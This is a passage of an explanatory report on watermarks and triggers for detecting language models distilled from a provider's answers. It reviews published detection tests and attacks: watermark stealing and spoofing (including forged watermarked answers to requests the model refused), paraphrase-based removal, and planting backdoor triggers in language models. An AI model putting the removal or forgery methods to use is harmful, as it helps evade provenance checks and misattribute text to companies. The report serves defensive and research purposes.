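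Anthropic does not discuss distillation in either explanation, but some of what it says is relevant to it. Code usually carries less of the watermark than prose, since a different token would often break the program, and coding is one of the main abilities that commercial copiers want. Comments in the code and the reasoning around it allow more choice of tokens. The watermark can't help to identify students trained on answers from the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026, or from the exchanges between May and July that it linked to Alibaba, because both came before the announcement.

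### Looking for the watermark in a student

Researchers at first deliberately produced radioactivity, the trace that a watermark leaves in a student model. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) describes students that learned to generate strongly watermarked text by imitating watermarked teachers. Watermarks that distorted the text very little took many samples to learn, and further training on ordinary text removed the ability. Both difficulties recur in later work.

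In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) developed a test for traces that the student's developer never intended. The ordinary watermark detector works poorly on the student's text. The student can learn which tokens are green after a given context only if that context appeared in watermarked text it was trained on, because the green list for one context gives no information about the list for another. After all other contexts, the student's token choices only add noise to the detector's result.

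Their test therefore focuses on contexts that the student has probably seen. If the student's weights are open, the owner feeds it watermarked text from the teacher and checks whether the student's most likely token at each position is green. If the student is available only through an online service, the owner generates new text with it and scores only the positions where the preceding tokens also occur in the teacher's watermarked text. The owner may score millions of tokens, but counts each combination of context and token only once, because a repeated phrase adds no new evidence. The owner also excludes contexts that appear in the prompt, since the student might be copying from it.

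Sander and colleagues had a Llama 2 model write 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, then trained an earlier Llama model on mixtures of watermarked and unmarked pairs. With 5% watermarked pairs and open weights, the test gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵, meaning that a model trained on no watermarked data would have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a result at least as extreme.

The test is much stronger with records of what the copier received. When the student was trained on one in ten of the recorded answers, the p-value fell below 10⁻³⁰, and with one in a thousand it was around 10⁻⁶. A provider that has traced a campaign to particular accounts would have such records, although resellers who mix copiers' requests with other customers' would dilute them.

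Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, give a simple formula for how much evidence a small trace provides. Suppose the owner tests n different contexts and finds that a share g of the student's next tokens are green, where γ is the share expected by chance. Then a safe upper bound on the p-value is

p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²).

The bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent values is likely to stray from its expected value. With γ = 0.5 and 10,000 contexts, a green share of 52% gives a p-value of about 0.0003, which is strong evidence, while 51% gives about 0.14, which is hardly any. The bound overstates the p-value, and an exact calculation for 51% gives about 0.02.

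Halving the green share's excess over 50% quadruples the number of contexts needed. By the same bound, a share of 51% takes about 35,000 contexts to reach a p-value of 0.001, and a share of 50.5% takes about 138,000. An owner can't always reach that p-value by asking more questions, because contexts that the student never saw in watermarked text bring the green share back towards 50%.

### Choosing words that a student will absorb

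A green-list watermark raises the score of every green token by the same amount, δ, however unlikely the token is. A provider can strengthen the trace by raising δ, but the teacher then chooses odd words more often and makes more mistakes. Xu and colleagues tried to get a stronger trace for the same loss of quality. They adapted antidistillation sampling, a technique for making a teacher's answers less useful to a student, to put a fingerprint in the answers instead.

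The provider doesn't know which model the copier will train, so it uses a small model of its own, the proxy, as a stand-in. At each step the proxy gives a probability q(t) to every token t, and L is the total probability of the green ones. The method changes the teacher's score for a token in proportion to

q(t) × (1 − L) if the token is green, and −q(t) × L if it is red.

Suppose L is 0.5 and the proxy gives a probability of 0.4 to both "so", which is green, and "thus", which is red. The score of "so" rises by 0.2 and the score of "thus" falls by 0.2. A green token with a probability of 0.001 gains only 0.0005, so the teacher is barely more likely to use it.

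The formula comes from estimating how much L would rise if the proxy took one small training step on token t. Computing this exactly would require a separate calculation through the whole network for every token in the vocabulary. Xu and colleagues avoid this by assuming that training on one token changes only that token's score. The assumption is exactly true if only the last layer of the proxy is trainable, and an approximation otherwise.

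They tested the method with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as the teacher and a small Qwen model as the proxy. When they tuned the method and the green list to leave the teacher equally accurate on school maths problems, their method gave a p-value of 0.01 and the green list gave 0.09. In a larger test, the student was a Llama model unlike the proxy, and the tester had only the student's text, not its training data. The method detected 55% of 100 fingerprinted students and flagged none of 100 clean ones. The green list detected 24%. With no false alarms among 100 models, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3%.

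With the fingerprint used in that test, the teacher solved about 67% of the maths problems, compared with about 80% with a weaker fingerprint. Few providers would accept that loss of accuracy for all their customers, and Xu and colleagues suggest fingerprinting only the answers sent to suspected copiers. A copier who also had unsuspected accounts would then train on a mixture of fingerprinted and ordinary answers, and the trace weakened as the fingerprinted share fell. The fingerprint's advantage over the green list also disappeared in some tests where the owner had the student's exact training data and the student differed from the proxy.

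### Ranking the real key against decoys

Counting favoured tokens works only where the student repeats contexts from its training. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) instead compares how texts would change a model's weights.

Chang and colleagues began with a student model whose weights they could inspect. They trained one copy of a base model on watermarked answers and another on unmarked answers from the same teacher, then compared the changes in weights. They treated the part of the first change that pointed in the same direction as the second as the ordinary effect of learning the task, and attributed the remainder to the watermark. Moving the watermarked student's weights a short way along this remaining direction destroyed the trace of the watermark, while much larger moves along the task direction left it detectable. They call the region where the trace survives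 a watermark basin because it is narrow in one direction and wide in the other. They mapped this region for only one student and one key.

An owner usually can't inspect the student's weights, so the test works from text, in these steps:

1. The owner takes a small clean model, the probe, and briefly trains it on unmarked answers from the teacher. For any answer, the probe's gradient is the direction in which its weights would have to move to make that answer more likely.
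2. The owner averages the gradients of the suspect's answers. It does the same for answers that the teacher writes under the real key, and for answers that the teacher writes under each of 999 decoy keys, which it has never used for customers.
3. All these averages look alike at first, because they mostly reflect the subject, the format and the language. The owner therefore collects answers from 43 clean models, finds the 100 directions in which their gradients vary most, and removes those directions from every average.
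4. The owner measures the angle between what remains for the suspect and what remains for each key, and ranks the 1,000 keys by how closely they align with the suspect.

The p-value is the real key's rank divided by 1,000, so first place gives 0.001 and third place gives 0.003. If the suspect model wasn't trained on watermarked answers, the real key is equivalent to another random key and every rank is equally likely, so the owner doesn't need to assume anything about how such models write.

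That guarantee holds on average over randomly drawn keys, but a provider uses a single key, whose false-positive rate may differ from the average. Chang and colleagues tested each of the 1,000 keys on clean models at a nominal false-positive rate of 5%. The median key had a rate of 4.3%, but one key in ten had a rate of 9.9% or more, and the worst reached about 25%. Because the number of clean models was limited, chance alone would give the worst key a rate of about 13.5%. Removing the shared directions was essential. Without that step, one key in twenty would have flagged about 40% of the clean models. A provider can run the same check on its own key before accusing anyone.

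### Detection rates and what lowers them

In their main experiment, Chang and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model write watermarked solutions to maths problems, then trained 1,200 student models of 24 different designs on 1,900 solutions each. The default watermark was TextSeal, a distortion-free scheme with two keys. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the new test detected 79% of students when the watermark used one-token contexts and 45% when it used three-token contexts. Sander and colleagues' test, in its version for students without open weights, detected 29% and 1.3% respectively.

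The next table gives detection rates at a looser false-positive rate of 1%. Every row after the first covers students based on Qwen2.5-3B.

| | New test, one-token contexts | New test, three-token contexts | Earlier test, one-token contexts | Earlier test, three-token contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 designs | 86% | 65% | 52% | 7% |
| Teacher at normal temperature (1.0) | 100% | 99% | 43% | 9% |
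| Teacher at low temperature (0.5) | 100% | 51% | 7% | 2% |
| 10% of the student's weights pruned | 100% | 94% | 49% | 8% |
| Reinforcement learning on maths | 100% | 93% | 42% | 0% |
| Further training on clean multilingual maths | 16% | 4% | 34% | 5% |
| Further training on clean code and science | 1% | 1% | 15% | 3% |

Low temperature makes the teacher choose its most likely words more often, which leaves the key fewer choices to influence. It made the earlier test ineffective and roughly halved the new test's detection rate for three-token contexts. A customer can often choose the temperature, so a copier might weaken detection without knowing about the watermark.

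Pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero to compress the model, made little difference to detection until it also damaged the student. After 20% pruning, the new test still detected 82% of students with three-token contexts, but their accuracy on school maths problems had dropped from about 71% to 58%.

The trace was still readable after reinforcement learning, in which the student produces its own answers and is rewarded for correct ones. But this training moved the student's weights only about one-ninetieth as far as the further training on code and science did, and it raised maths accuracy by at most about two points. Commercial developers often use far more reinforcement learning, and the experiment doesn't show whether the trace would survive that.

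Further training on clean answers weakened the trace the most. Training on the code and science set, which had 1,900 examples, as many as the student had originally learned from, reduced the new test to chance. The earlier test did better than the new one on these students when the contexts were one token long. Accuracy rose by one to five percentage points on school maths and fell by one to four on harder competition problems, so the copier would have lost little performance. Companies normally train a model on several kinds of data, so many would weaken the trace this way unintentionally.

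Chang and colleagues maintain that the watermark is still in the weights after this training, even though it no longer shows in the text. A test with full access to the weights detected at least 92% of the students, at a 5% false-positive rate, when it used the exact answers they had trained on. But the researchers acknowledge in an appendix that this shows the students still remembered those answers, not that the watermark survived. On new prompts, the test's detection rate fell by 41 to 87 percentage points. Their other evidence is that the further training moved the weights mostly at right angles to the watermark's direction, which is consistent with survival but does not help an owner who can see only text.

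The share of watermarked data matters just as much. With three-token contexts, the new test did no better than chance when 10% or less of the student's training examples carried the watermark, and its detection rate exceeded 90% only when three-quarters did. Sander and colleagues found a trace of a watermark at a 5% share, but they had access to the student's weights and had trained it on many more, though shorter, examples. The students in the main experiment also had unusually large trainable additions to their weights, and detection fell to 16% with the smallest additions tested.

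The owner also has to test the model on the right subject. Student models trained on maths competition problems showed the watermark when tested on other problems from the same collection, but at a 1% false-positive rate and with one-token contexts, detection dropped to 14% on school maths, 5% on code and 1% on general conversation. A provider with logs of the copier's prompts would know which subjects to test. Failing to find the watermark on one subject doesn't show that the model wasn't trained on watermarked text.

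Chang and colleagues argue that the test mostly misses students that failed to learn the task, so a student can't escape detection without giving up the copied ability. Their results broadly support this, but students based on the plain version of Qwen3-8B are a notable exception. They solved 87% of school maths problems, yet the test, using three-token contexts and a 0.1% false-positive rate, detected only 24% of these students. It detected 92% of the students based on the instruction-trained version of the same model.

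These results are also the closest public evidence on Claude's watermark. With a SynthID watermark, the new test detected all 50 students when the watermark used one-token contexts and 96% when it used three-token contexts, at a 1% false-positive rate. Anthropic says only that its scheme uses "a few words" of context, which could match either setting or a longer context that is harder to detect. The test needs only modest computing power. Preparing the 1,000 keys takes about 450 hours on one graphics processor, and testing each suspect model then takes less than two hours, not counting the 1,900 questions it has to answer.

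### A watermark inside the teacher's weights

te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026), in *WoE Wrote It?*, put the watermark in the weights instead of the sampling procedure. Their method, published in August, works on mixture-of-experts models, which divide many of their layers into sub-networks called experts and send each token through only a few of them. They trained three secretly chosen experts to favour a green list containing a quarter of the vocabulary. To check a text, the owner runs it through the marked model, notes which tokens pass through those experts, and counts how often a green token comes next. The owner then compares this count with what the unmarked model would have produced.

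The researchers designed this watermark for cases where someone steals the weights and runs the model with their own sampling procedure, but they also tested distillation. Two marked teachers, OLMoE and a small DeepSeek model, each wrote continuations of 40,000 text openings. The researchers then trained a Llama 3 8B model, which has no experts, on each teacher's texts. The detector flagged 79.2% of the texts by OLMoE's student and 81.1% of those by DeepSeek's, compared with 1.4% and 1.3% for students of unmarked teachers. Since the students learned from text alone, the watermark should be similarly detectable in a model trained on purchased answers.

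These are percentages of texts, whereas Chang and colleagues counted models, so the figures are not comparable. An owner could judge a model by combining results from several texts. If those results were independent, ten texts from a student of a watermarked teacher would produce about eight detections, while ten from a control student would have roughly a one-in-eight chance of producing at least one.

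The watermark may be easier to inherit than the others because its green list never changes, so a student can learn to favor certain words in every context instead of learning a different list for each one. The watermark lowered the teachers' benchmark accuracy by half a point or less, but it made their text 13% to 16% harder for a separate model to predict. The students were trained only on text from the marked teachers, and te Lintelo and colleagues did not then train them on clean text, the step that defeated the decoy-key test.

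## Can a copier discover the watermark or remove it before training?

A copier could check whether the teacher's answers carry a watermark, then work out enough of its secret rule to avoid the words it favours. The copier could also skip both steps and have another model rewrite every answer. In published experiments, checking cost a few dollars and working out the rule cost under $50. Rewriting was also affordable, but the student learned much less from the rewritten answers.

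### Noticing that a watermark exists

With a distortion-free scheme, someone without the key can learn nothing about the watermark from a single answer, but a copier who collects many answers produced with the same key can learn more. Chang and colleagues assume that the typical copier trains on the answers without knowing they are watermarked.

*Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) presents tests that need only prompts and the model's responses. The test for green lists works because the last few tokens determine the list. When those tokens change, a watermarked model's preference between two words can shift sharply, and the shift is the same whatever came earlier in the text. An ordinary model's preference shifts much less regularly.

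Another of their tests is for schemes that take their random numbers from a fixed secret list, starting at a random place each time. If the list has k starting places, one prompt can produce at most k different answers, and after n requests the expected number of different answers is

k(1 − (1 − 1/k)ⁿ).

If k = 256, requesting the opening of a story 1,000 times would produce only about 251 different openings, whereas an ordinary model would hardly ever repeat one.

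Each test cost less than $3 at GPT-4o's prices in November 2024. On seven open models, the right test found the watermark in most settings, and false alarms were rare. The tests found no watermark in GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro, but they were run long before Anthropic announced a watermark for Claude. The green-list test also detected SynthID-Text on Gemma 7B, an open Google model, even though that scheme is distortion-free. Switching the watermark off for every second request did little to hide most schemes.

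A copier doesn't need a test to learn that the best-known commercial watermarks exist, because Google and Anthropic have announced theirs and keep only the keys secret.

Cryptographers have tried to hide even the watermark's existence. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2024) defines a watermark as undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish the watermarked model from the original, except with negligible probability. Gloaguen and colleagues explain that the model in this scheme writes normally until the text is surprising enough, measured by the sum of −log p over the tokens so far, where p is the probability the model gave each token. The system then uses that text and the key to steer later token choices.

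Suppose the threshold is 100 bits, so any particular stretch has a probability of at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰. 16 million answers form about 10¹⁴ pairs, and the chance that any two share the same stretch is about 10⁻¹⁶. The copier therefore never sees the key favour the same word in the same context twice, so it has no pattern to find.

An undetectable watermark has no recurring pattern for a copier to find or a student model to learn, so the student could probably pick it up only by memorising whole passages. A provider who uses one can therefore expect to lose most or all of the watermark's radioactivity, the detectable trace it leaves in models trained on the text.

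The scheme is also hard to use in practice, mainly because it generates text slowly. Gloaguen and colleagues tried a simpler version, which applies Aaronson's watermark only after sufficiently surprising text. Raising the surprise threshold weakened their own test for the watermark faster than it weakened the owner's detector, so an intermediate threshold may hide the watermark from the test while the owner can still detect it. They did not train student models on the text.

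### Working out the rule

Watermark stealing uses a model's answers to estimate which words its watermark favours, without learning the key. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, did this on two Llama models for several green-list schemes, which favour a certain list of words in each context. A word that follows a context more often than in ordinary text is probably on the green list for that context. The attack used 30,000 answers, which would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's prices in January 2024, and about 10,000 worked nearly as well.

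An outsider with the estimated rule can spoof the watermark, or write text that falsely carries it. In the main tests, about 80% or more of the spoofed texts were of good quality and triggered a detector set to flag one in 1,000 ordinary texts. Spoofing also worked for answers to harmful requests, including requests that the imitated model always refused. A forger could therefore make a company appear responsible for text its model would not write, and the possibility of forgery also complicates any accusation of copying.

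The same estimate helps to remove a watermark. Jovanović and colleagues tested Dipper, a paraphrasing model, on long texts watermarked with the scheme then thought most robust. Dipper alone removed the watermark from at most 3% of the texts, but it removed 76–90% of the watermarks when guided by the estimated rule.

A longer context makes the rule harder to estimate and the watermark harder for a student to learn. For a scheme that combined the three preceding tokens, spoofing succeeded 54% to 77% of the time. But the longer context also made removal easier, because changing any one of the three tokens changes the green list. Without knowing the rule, Dipper removed the watermark in between 71% and 92% of texts.

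Later attacks need less data. *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (2026) describes one that learns from 10,000 watermarked texts. In several removal tests, the detector's score for telling watermarked from ordinary text fell to between 0.37 and 0.51, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

Some newer schemes aim to make a watermark impossible to forge without the key. *Let Watermarks Speak* (2024) describes its scheme as robust, unforgeable and cryptographically undetectable. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) builds on digital signatures, which only the holder of a private key can create. Such guarantees are useful to a company that fears being blamed for text it didn't write, but they are poorly suited to catching copiers. A student has no key, so writing new text with its teacher's watermark counts as forgery, and no student can learn to produce a watermark that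 is unforgeable. The definition of unforgeability doesn't rule out a trace too weak to detect in any one text, which an owner might find by combining thousands of answers.

### Rewriting the answers before training

A copier only has to keep the watermark out of the student, so the answers' overall effect on the student matters more than any individual answer. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a copier can do this in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* They had GLM-4-9B, a Chinese open model, write 200,000 watermarked questions and answers, then trained Llama-7B and a smaller Llama model on them. The watermarks were Kirchenbauer and colleagues' green list and SynthID-Text, with contexts of different lengths.

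The study compared three ways to keep the watermark out of the student's output. The first used Dipper, a paraphrasing model, to reword the training data. The second also used Dipper, but guided it with an estimate of the watermark's rule, which can be made without knowing which scheme the teacher used. The third left the training data unchanged and used the estimate to correct the student's word choices as it generated text.

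The table shows the results for Llama-7B. The p-values come from 30,000 tokens of the student's text, with one-token contexts, and a small value means the owner can detect the trace. The scores are averages over both watermarks and three context lengths. MT-Bench rates a model's conversation out of 10, and TruthfulQA consists of questions about common misconceptions.

| | Green list, p-value | SynthID-Text, p-value | MT-Bench | ARC-Challenge | TruthfulQA |
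|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B before distillation | – | – | 2.64 | 41.8% | 34.1% |
| Distilled, no removal | 8 × 10⁻⁷⁹ | 2 × 10⁻²⁸ | 4.10 | 45.1% | 41.5% |
| Paraphrased data | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.015 | 3.16 | 42.6% | 40.1% |
| Paraphrased data, guided by the rule | 0.74 | 0.45 | 2.71 | 41.0% | 39.4% |
| Correction while the student writes | 0.012 | 0.044 | 4.02 | 45.2% | 43.4% |

After ordinary paraphrasing, the owner could still easily detect a green-list trace, and the student kept only about a third of its MT-Bench improvement from distillation. Guided paraphrasing removed the trace but also nearly all of that improvement, and it left the student slightly worse at ARC than before distillation. The damage was smaller on TruthfulQA, where the student only had to choose among given answers.

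Correcting the student's word choices preserved almost all of the improvement. Pan and colleagues explain that a watermark depends only on the last few tokens, while knowledge depends on much more of the text, so the correction mostly leaves knowledge intact. Their figures suggest that a faint trace of the watermark remains, although they conclude that the method eliminates it. For the green list, the p-value fell from 0.099 on 10,000 tokens to 0.034 on 20,000 and 0.012 on 30,000. A small, steady excess of green tokens would produce this pattern, and at the same rate 100,000 tokens would give a p-value of about 0.00002. An owner could collect that much text from a few hundred answers.

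The correction also works only while the copier controls how the student generates text. If the copier publishes the student's weights, anyone can run the model without the correction and test its output for the watermark.

Context length mattered as much as the removal method. With two-token contexts, ordinary paraphrasing removed the green-list trace so thoroughly that a test on a million tokens did not detect it. SynthID-Text left no detectable trace at that length even without paraphrasing (p = 0.58). However, the decoy-key test that Chang and colleagues published in 2026 detected SynthID in most students even with three-token contexts. A better detector may therefore find traces that were too weak for Pan and colleagues' detector. Paraphrased training data was not among the conditions that Chang and colleagues set out to vary.

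A commercial copier could afford to paraphrase its training data. Pan and colleagues took 31.8 hours on eight H800 processors to paraphrase 200,000 examples, or about 4.6 processor-seconds each. At that rate, paraphrasing the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February 2026 would take about 20,000 processor-hours, which would cost about $50,000 if a processor rents for $2.50 an hour.

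The loss of quality is the bigger drawback, but its size depends heavily on the paraphraser. Dipper dates from 2023, and a student trained on its rewrites is partly learning from Dipper. A copier today could use a much stronger open model and would probably lose less quality. But the rewriting model has to preserve every step of a difficult argument, and a copier whose own model can do that reliably has less to gain from the teacher.

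A company that copies several American models at once may weaken their watermarks without trying, because it mixes them. Pan and colleagues trained a student on equal numbers of answers from two teachers, one with a green list and one with SynthID-Text. The detection p-values rose from about 10⁻²⁸ to 10⁻⁸ for the green list and from 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.003 for SynthID. As they added more teachers with different green-list keys but kept the amount of data constant, detection became harder and the student's performance stayed about the same.

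### The impossibility argument

In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove it without making the text significantly worse. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions.

The first assumption is that the attacker can tell whether a changed answer is still as good as the original. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality, and that a long series of such changes can lead efficiently from any good answer to any other.

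The attacker then changes the answer repeatedly and rejects every change that makes it worse. After enough steps, the text is effectively a random choice among all good answers to the question. A usable detector rarely flags text without the watermark, so watermarked answers must be a small share of the good ones, and the final text is very unlikely to be among them. The attacker doesn't need the key or need to know which scheme was used. The final text can also differ in meaning from the original, so an essay can become a different essay that would get the same grade.

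The number of steps the attack needs grows with 1/(1 − g), where g is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how slowly the text loses its connection to the starting point. A g of 0.9 gives a factor of 10, and a g of 0.9999 gives 10,000. Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on three watermarks in text from Llama 2 7B. It lowered the average detection score for the green-list watermark from 6.2 standard deviations to 1.6, below the usual threshold for significance, and GPT-4 judged the original texts only slightly better. Zhang and colleagues expect the attack to get easier as models become better judges.

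Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested both assumptions on text from Llama 3.1 70B. They could not calculate g, so they checked whether a heavily edited text could still be matched to its original. Each text had been edited between 100 and 1,000 times, and in all 4,555 tests language models correctly identified which of two starting texts it came from. The edits had therefore not come close to producing a random good answer.

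Judging text quality was difficult too. The best automatic judge scored 77% against human ratings on a measure that combines missed and false detections. The attacks removed the watermark from 26% of texts on average, but the success rate fell to about 10% when counting only texts that people judged to be as good as before. By this stricter count, the most successful pairing of attack and watermark still had a 49% success rate.

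This is good evidence that the general attack was inefficient in 2025, but weaker evidence about distillation. The theorem is about removing the watermark from one text, and a copier can leave it in many texts as long as the student doesn't learn it. With three-token contexts, Chang and colleagues' test was reliable only when most of the training examples were watermarked, so removing the watermark from some of them could be enough. The copier could also discard any examples that the removal made worse.

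In other ways the copier's task is harder than the one in the theorem. The copier needs the particular facts and reasoning in the answer, whereas a teacher marking homework might be satisfied with an equally good essay on another theme. A judge that approves slightly wrong answers would let errors into a training set of millions of examples. This problem is smaller in mathematics and programming, where a copier can often check the final answer or run the code.

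Each round of edits also adds computing time. Harel-Canada and colleagues report 213 seconds for one rewrite of a whole document, while Pan and colleagues needed a few seconds per example when processing many at once. Even at the faster rate, rewriting each of 16 million answers 100 times would take about two million processor-hours and cost $5 million at the same rental price, not counting the judge. Most copiers would do better to paraphrase once and accept a weak trace of the watermark.

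### Marking habits instead of words

If rewriting removes patterns in word choice, a provider could instead give the teacher a recognisable behaviour. *Asking Back* (Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2026) used standing instructions to make Llama 3.3 70B end its answers with a follow-up question, such as what the user wants the result for. One version told the model to do this every time, and another for about 20% of prompts. A third version asked no question but added a phrase of advice, such as "in practice, this works best when", to about 20% of answers.

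Researchers trained 63 small student models from the Gemma, OLMo and Qwen families on about 3,000 answers each, then used another language model to look for the habit in the students' replies.

| | Teacher | Gemma | OLMo | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No habit planted, follow-up questions | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Follow-up question every time | 90.9% | 80.9% | 73.6% | 41.1% |
| Follow-up question for about 20% of prompts | 17.9% | 15.5% | 32.0% | 16.0% |

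Students also learned to add the advice. They did so in 7% to 12% of their replies, at least four times the rate without the planted habit. If the coverage argument is right, habits this frequent should transfer.

Yang and colleagues tested paraphrasing by using Dipper to reword the users' prompts, then collecting new answers from the teacher. The teacher's rate of follow-up questions fell from 91% to 60%, and the rate among Gemma students fell from 81% to about 48%, with a range of 34% to 58% over three training runs. This is weak evidence that a copier could remove the watermark by paraphrasing, because a copier would paraphrase the teacher's answers, as Pan and colleagues did. The follow-up questions may well survive that, since a faithful paraphrase of a question is still a question, but Yang and colleagues leave that experiment to future work.

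Yang and colleagues also didn't test a copier who knows about the habit. Such a copier could delete the closing questions before training and lose almost nothing of value, because the answer is complete without them. Advice within an answer is harder to remove, but a copier who knew what to look for could filter the training data with gpt-oss-120b, the openly available model that Yang and colleagues used to find the habits.

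A habit of ending nine in ten answers with a question is easy to notice. The 20% version is harder to notice, and users did not seem to mind it in a small study where twenty people, all lab members or invited participants, rated conversations with and without the habits. The average ratings differed by at most 0.2 points on a five-point scale, but the study was designed only to rule out a difference of a full point.

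Unlike a green-list watermark, the habits in *Asking Back* have no key, so anyone who learns what the habit is can look for it, remove it or imitate it. The owner also can't calculate how often an innocent model would show the habit, whereas someone with a watermark key can calculate how often ordinary text would appear watermarked. Many assistants ask follow-up questions, and the low rates in the table's first row come from students whose teacher rarely asked them. An owner would have to measure how common the habit is among unrelated models before treating it as evidence of copying.

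## Do secret triggers reach the copy?

A secret trigger in a model's weights rarely reaches a copy trained only on the model's text. The trigger is more likely to transfer if the copier's prompts set it off, if the copier can see the model's output probabilities, or if the owner ties it to something the copy has to learn anyway.

A developer plants a trigger by adding training examples that pair it with a chosen response, along with enough ordinary examples that the model behaves normally when the trigger is absent. A trigger can prove ownership, act as a password for knowledge that the model otherwise doesn't reveal, or keep a model safe after a customer has trained it further. Using a trigger to identify a distilled copy is harder than any of these, because the trigger has to work in a model that the owner didn't train.

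### Triggers in image classifiers

*Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) marked image classifiers by training them on 100 abstract pictures with randomly chosen labels, which had little effect on their accuracy on ordinary images. The researchers added two of these pictures to every batch of training images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the marked model gave all 100 pictures their chosen labels and classified 93.8% of ordinary test images correctly. An unmarked model classified 93.4% of the ordinary images correctly and matched only seven of the 100 labels, about as many as guessing would.

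The owner publishes a cryptographic commitment in advance, which fixes the pictures and labels without revealing them. This prevents false claims, because nobody can then pick pictures to suit a model they have already seen.

The marks survived four kinds of further training when the model had learned the trigger pictures from the start. Adi and colleagues did not test distillation, and their definition of a hard-to-remove trigger excludes adversaries who train a new model from scratch. Someone who distills a model does much the same thing, but with the teacher's answers instead of true labels.

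Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020) found in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* that copying a model removed such marks almost entirely. To see why, they trained a small network to read handwritten digits and to give a planted label to any digit with a white square in the corner. The marked digits activated fewer neurons than ordinary digits did, and different ones. The network had in effect learned two separate tasks, so a copy trained only on its answers to ordinary digits learns to read digits but doesn't learn the planted label.

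Their remedy makes the network use the same neurons for both tasks. Suppose the owner wants the network to label a marked "1" as a "9". Ordinary training puts the marked 1s in a cluster of their own inside the network, then assigns that cluster the label 9. Entangled training mixes the marked 1s with the genuine 9s, using a quantity called the soft nearest neighbour loss. For each image i, it is

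−log( Σ exp(−d²/T) over images in i's own group ÷ Σ exp(−d²/T) over all other images ),

where the two groups are the marked 1s and the genuine 9s, d is the distance from i to another image in the network's internal representation, and T sets how quickly distant images stop counting. If all of an image's close neighbours belong to its own group, the fraction is near 1 and the loss is near 0. If the groups are evenly mixed, the fraction is about one half and the loss about 0.69. The owner rewards the network for a high value, so the groups blend. A student that learns to recognise 9s from this teacher then tends to learn features that respond to marked 1s too.

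Jia and colleagues gave the copier the teacher's training inputs and network design. The table shows how often the copy gave the planted label, minus the rate for unmarked models. It also shows how much accuracy the teacher lost with entanglement compared with an ordinary trigger.

| | Ordinary trigger in the copy | Entangled trigger in the copy | Teacher's loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3% | 65.7% | 0.1 points |
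| Clothing | 9.0% | 58.1% | 0.2 points |
| Spoken words | 3.6% | 41.7% | 0.6 points |
| Clothing, deeper network | 5.7% | 24.6% | 3.3 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.8% | 18.7% | 0.4 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.3% | 21.6% | 0.3 points |

On average, 38% of marked inputs still worked in the copy, compared with 6% for ordinary triggers. The teacher lost 0.8 points of accuracy. The researchers calculate that fewer than 100 queries would support a claim of ownership with 95% confidence. That standard could wrongly flag one innocent model in 20, so an owner would want more queries before accusing anyone. The trigger was weakest on the harder tasks and in the deeper network, conditions closer to those of today's commercial models.

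### Marks without a trigger

*Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (Karim, Feigl and colleagues, September 2026) describes TwinMark, a more recent method for classifiers that needs no trigger. It hides a 64-bit message in the outputs that a copier imitates. A classifier computes a score for every class before turning the scores into probabilities. TwinMark adds to these scores a small pattern that depends on a secret key and the predicted class. To read the message, the owner averages the suspect model's scores over ordinary pictures of each class and uses the key to recover each bit from the averages.

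The method writes the same message into the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that some services sell as summaries of an image. It encodes the message in how these numbers vary together across a fixed set of public images.

An unmarked model should match about 32 of the 64 bits by chance. The test requires 46 matches, which an unmarked model should reach less than once in 2,000 tries. In ten runs on CIFAR-100, the test detected every student that had imitated the output being tested. Students trained on the teacher's scores got 11% of the bits wrong in their own scores, and those trained on its embeddings got 3% wrong in their own embeddings. A student's other output matched the message no better than chance. The test also detected 39 of 40 students whose designs differed from the teacher's. Marking lowered the teacher's accuracy by 1.3 points.

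A copier can easily evade the embedding mark by applying the same rotation to every embedding. This preserves the distances between embeddings but stops the owner from reading the message. The score mark is harder to remove without losing accuracy. Four of five standard removal methods erased it, but they also lowered the students' accuracy by about 12 to 19 points. Unmarked models lost as much accuracy from the same methods, so the methods themselves caused the loss, and a gentler one might erase the mark without it.

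TwinMark also requires the service to return all its scores or its embeddings. Karim and colleagues exclude services that return only a label or the few most likely classes. A chatbot that returns only text gives the copier even less to imitate.

### Composite triggers in language models

De Muri and colleagues designed a composite trigger to survive distillation, because the existing backdoors they tested mostly failed to reach students. It consists of several words that are each common but rarely appear together in the prompts a copier is likely to use. For the Alpaca dataset, the words were "following", "given" and "sentence", each of which appears there thousands of times.

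The trigger was planted using training examples that had the three words at separate random places in the instruction, paired with the planted response. Every ordinary training example that contained any of the words was removed. The teacher was therefore trained on few examples that pair just one of these words with an ordinary response, which may partly explain why the method works. A single word slightly raises the teacher's probability of the planted response, usually without changing its answer. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities is exposed to this small shift thousands of times.

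Another experiment supports that explanation. De Muri and colleagues removed all Alpaca prompts that contained a trigger word, then gradually put them back. The trigger transferred more strongly as they restored more prompts, and most of the effect came from prompts with only one trigger word.

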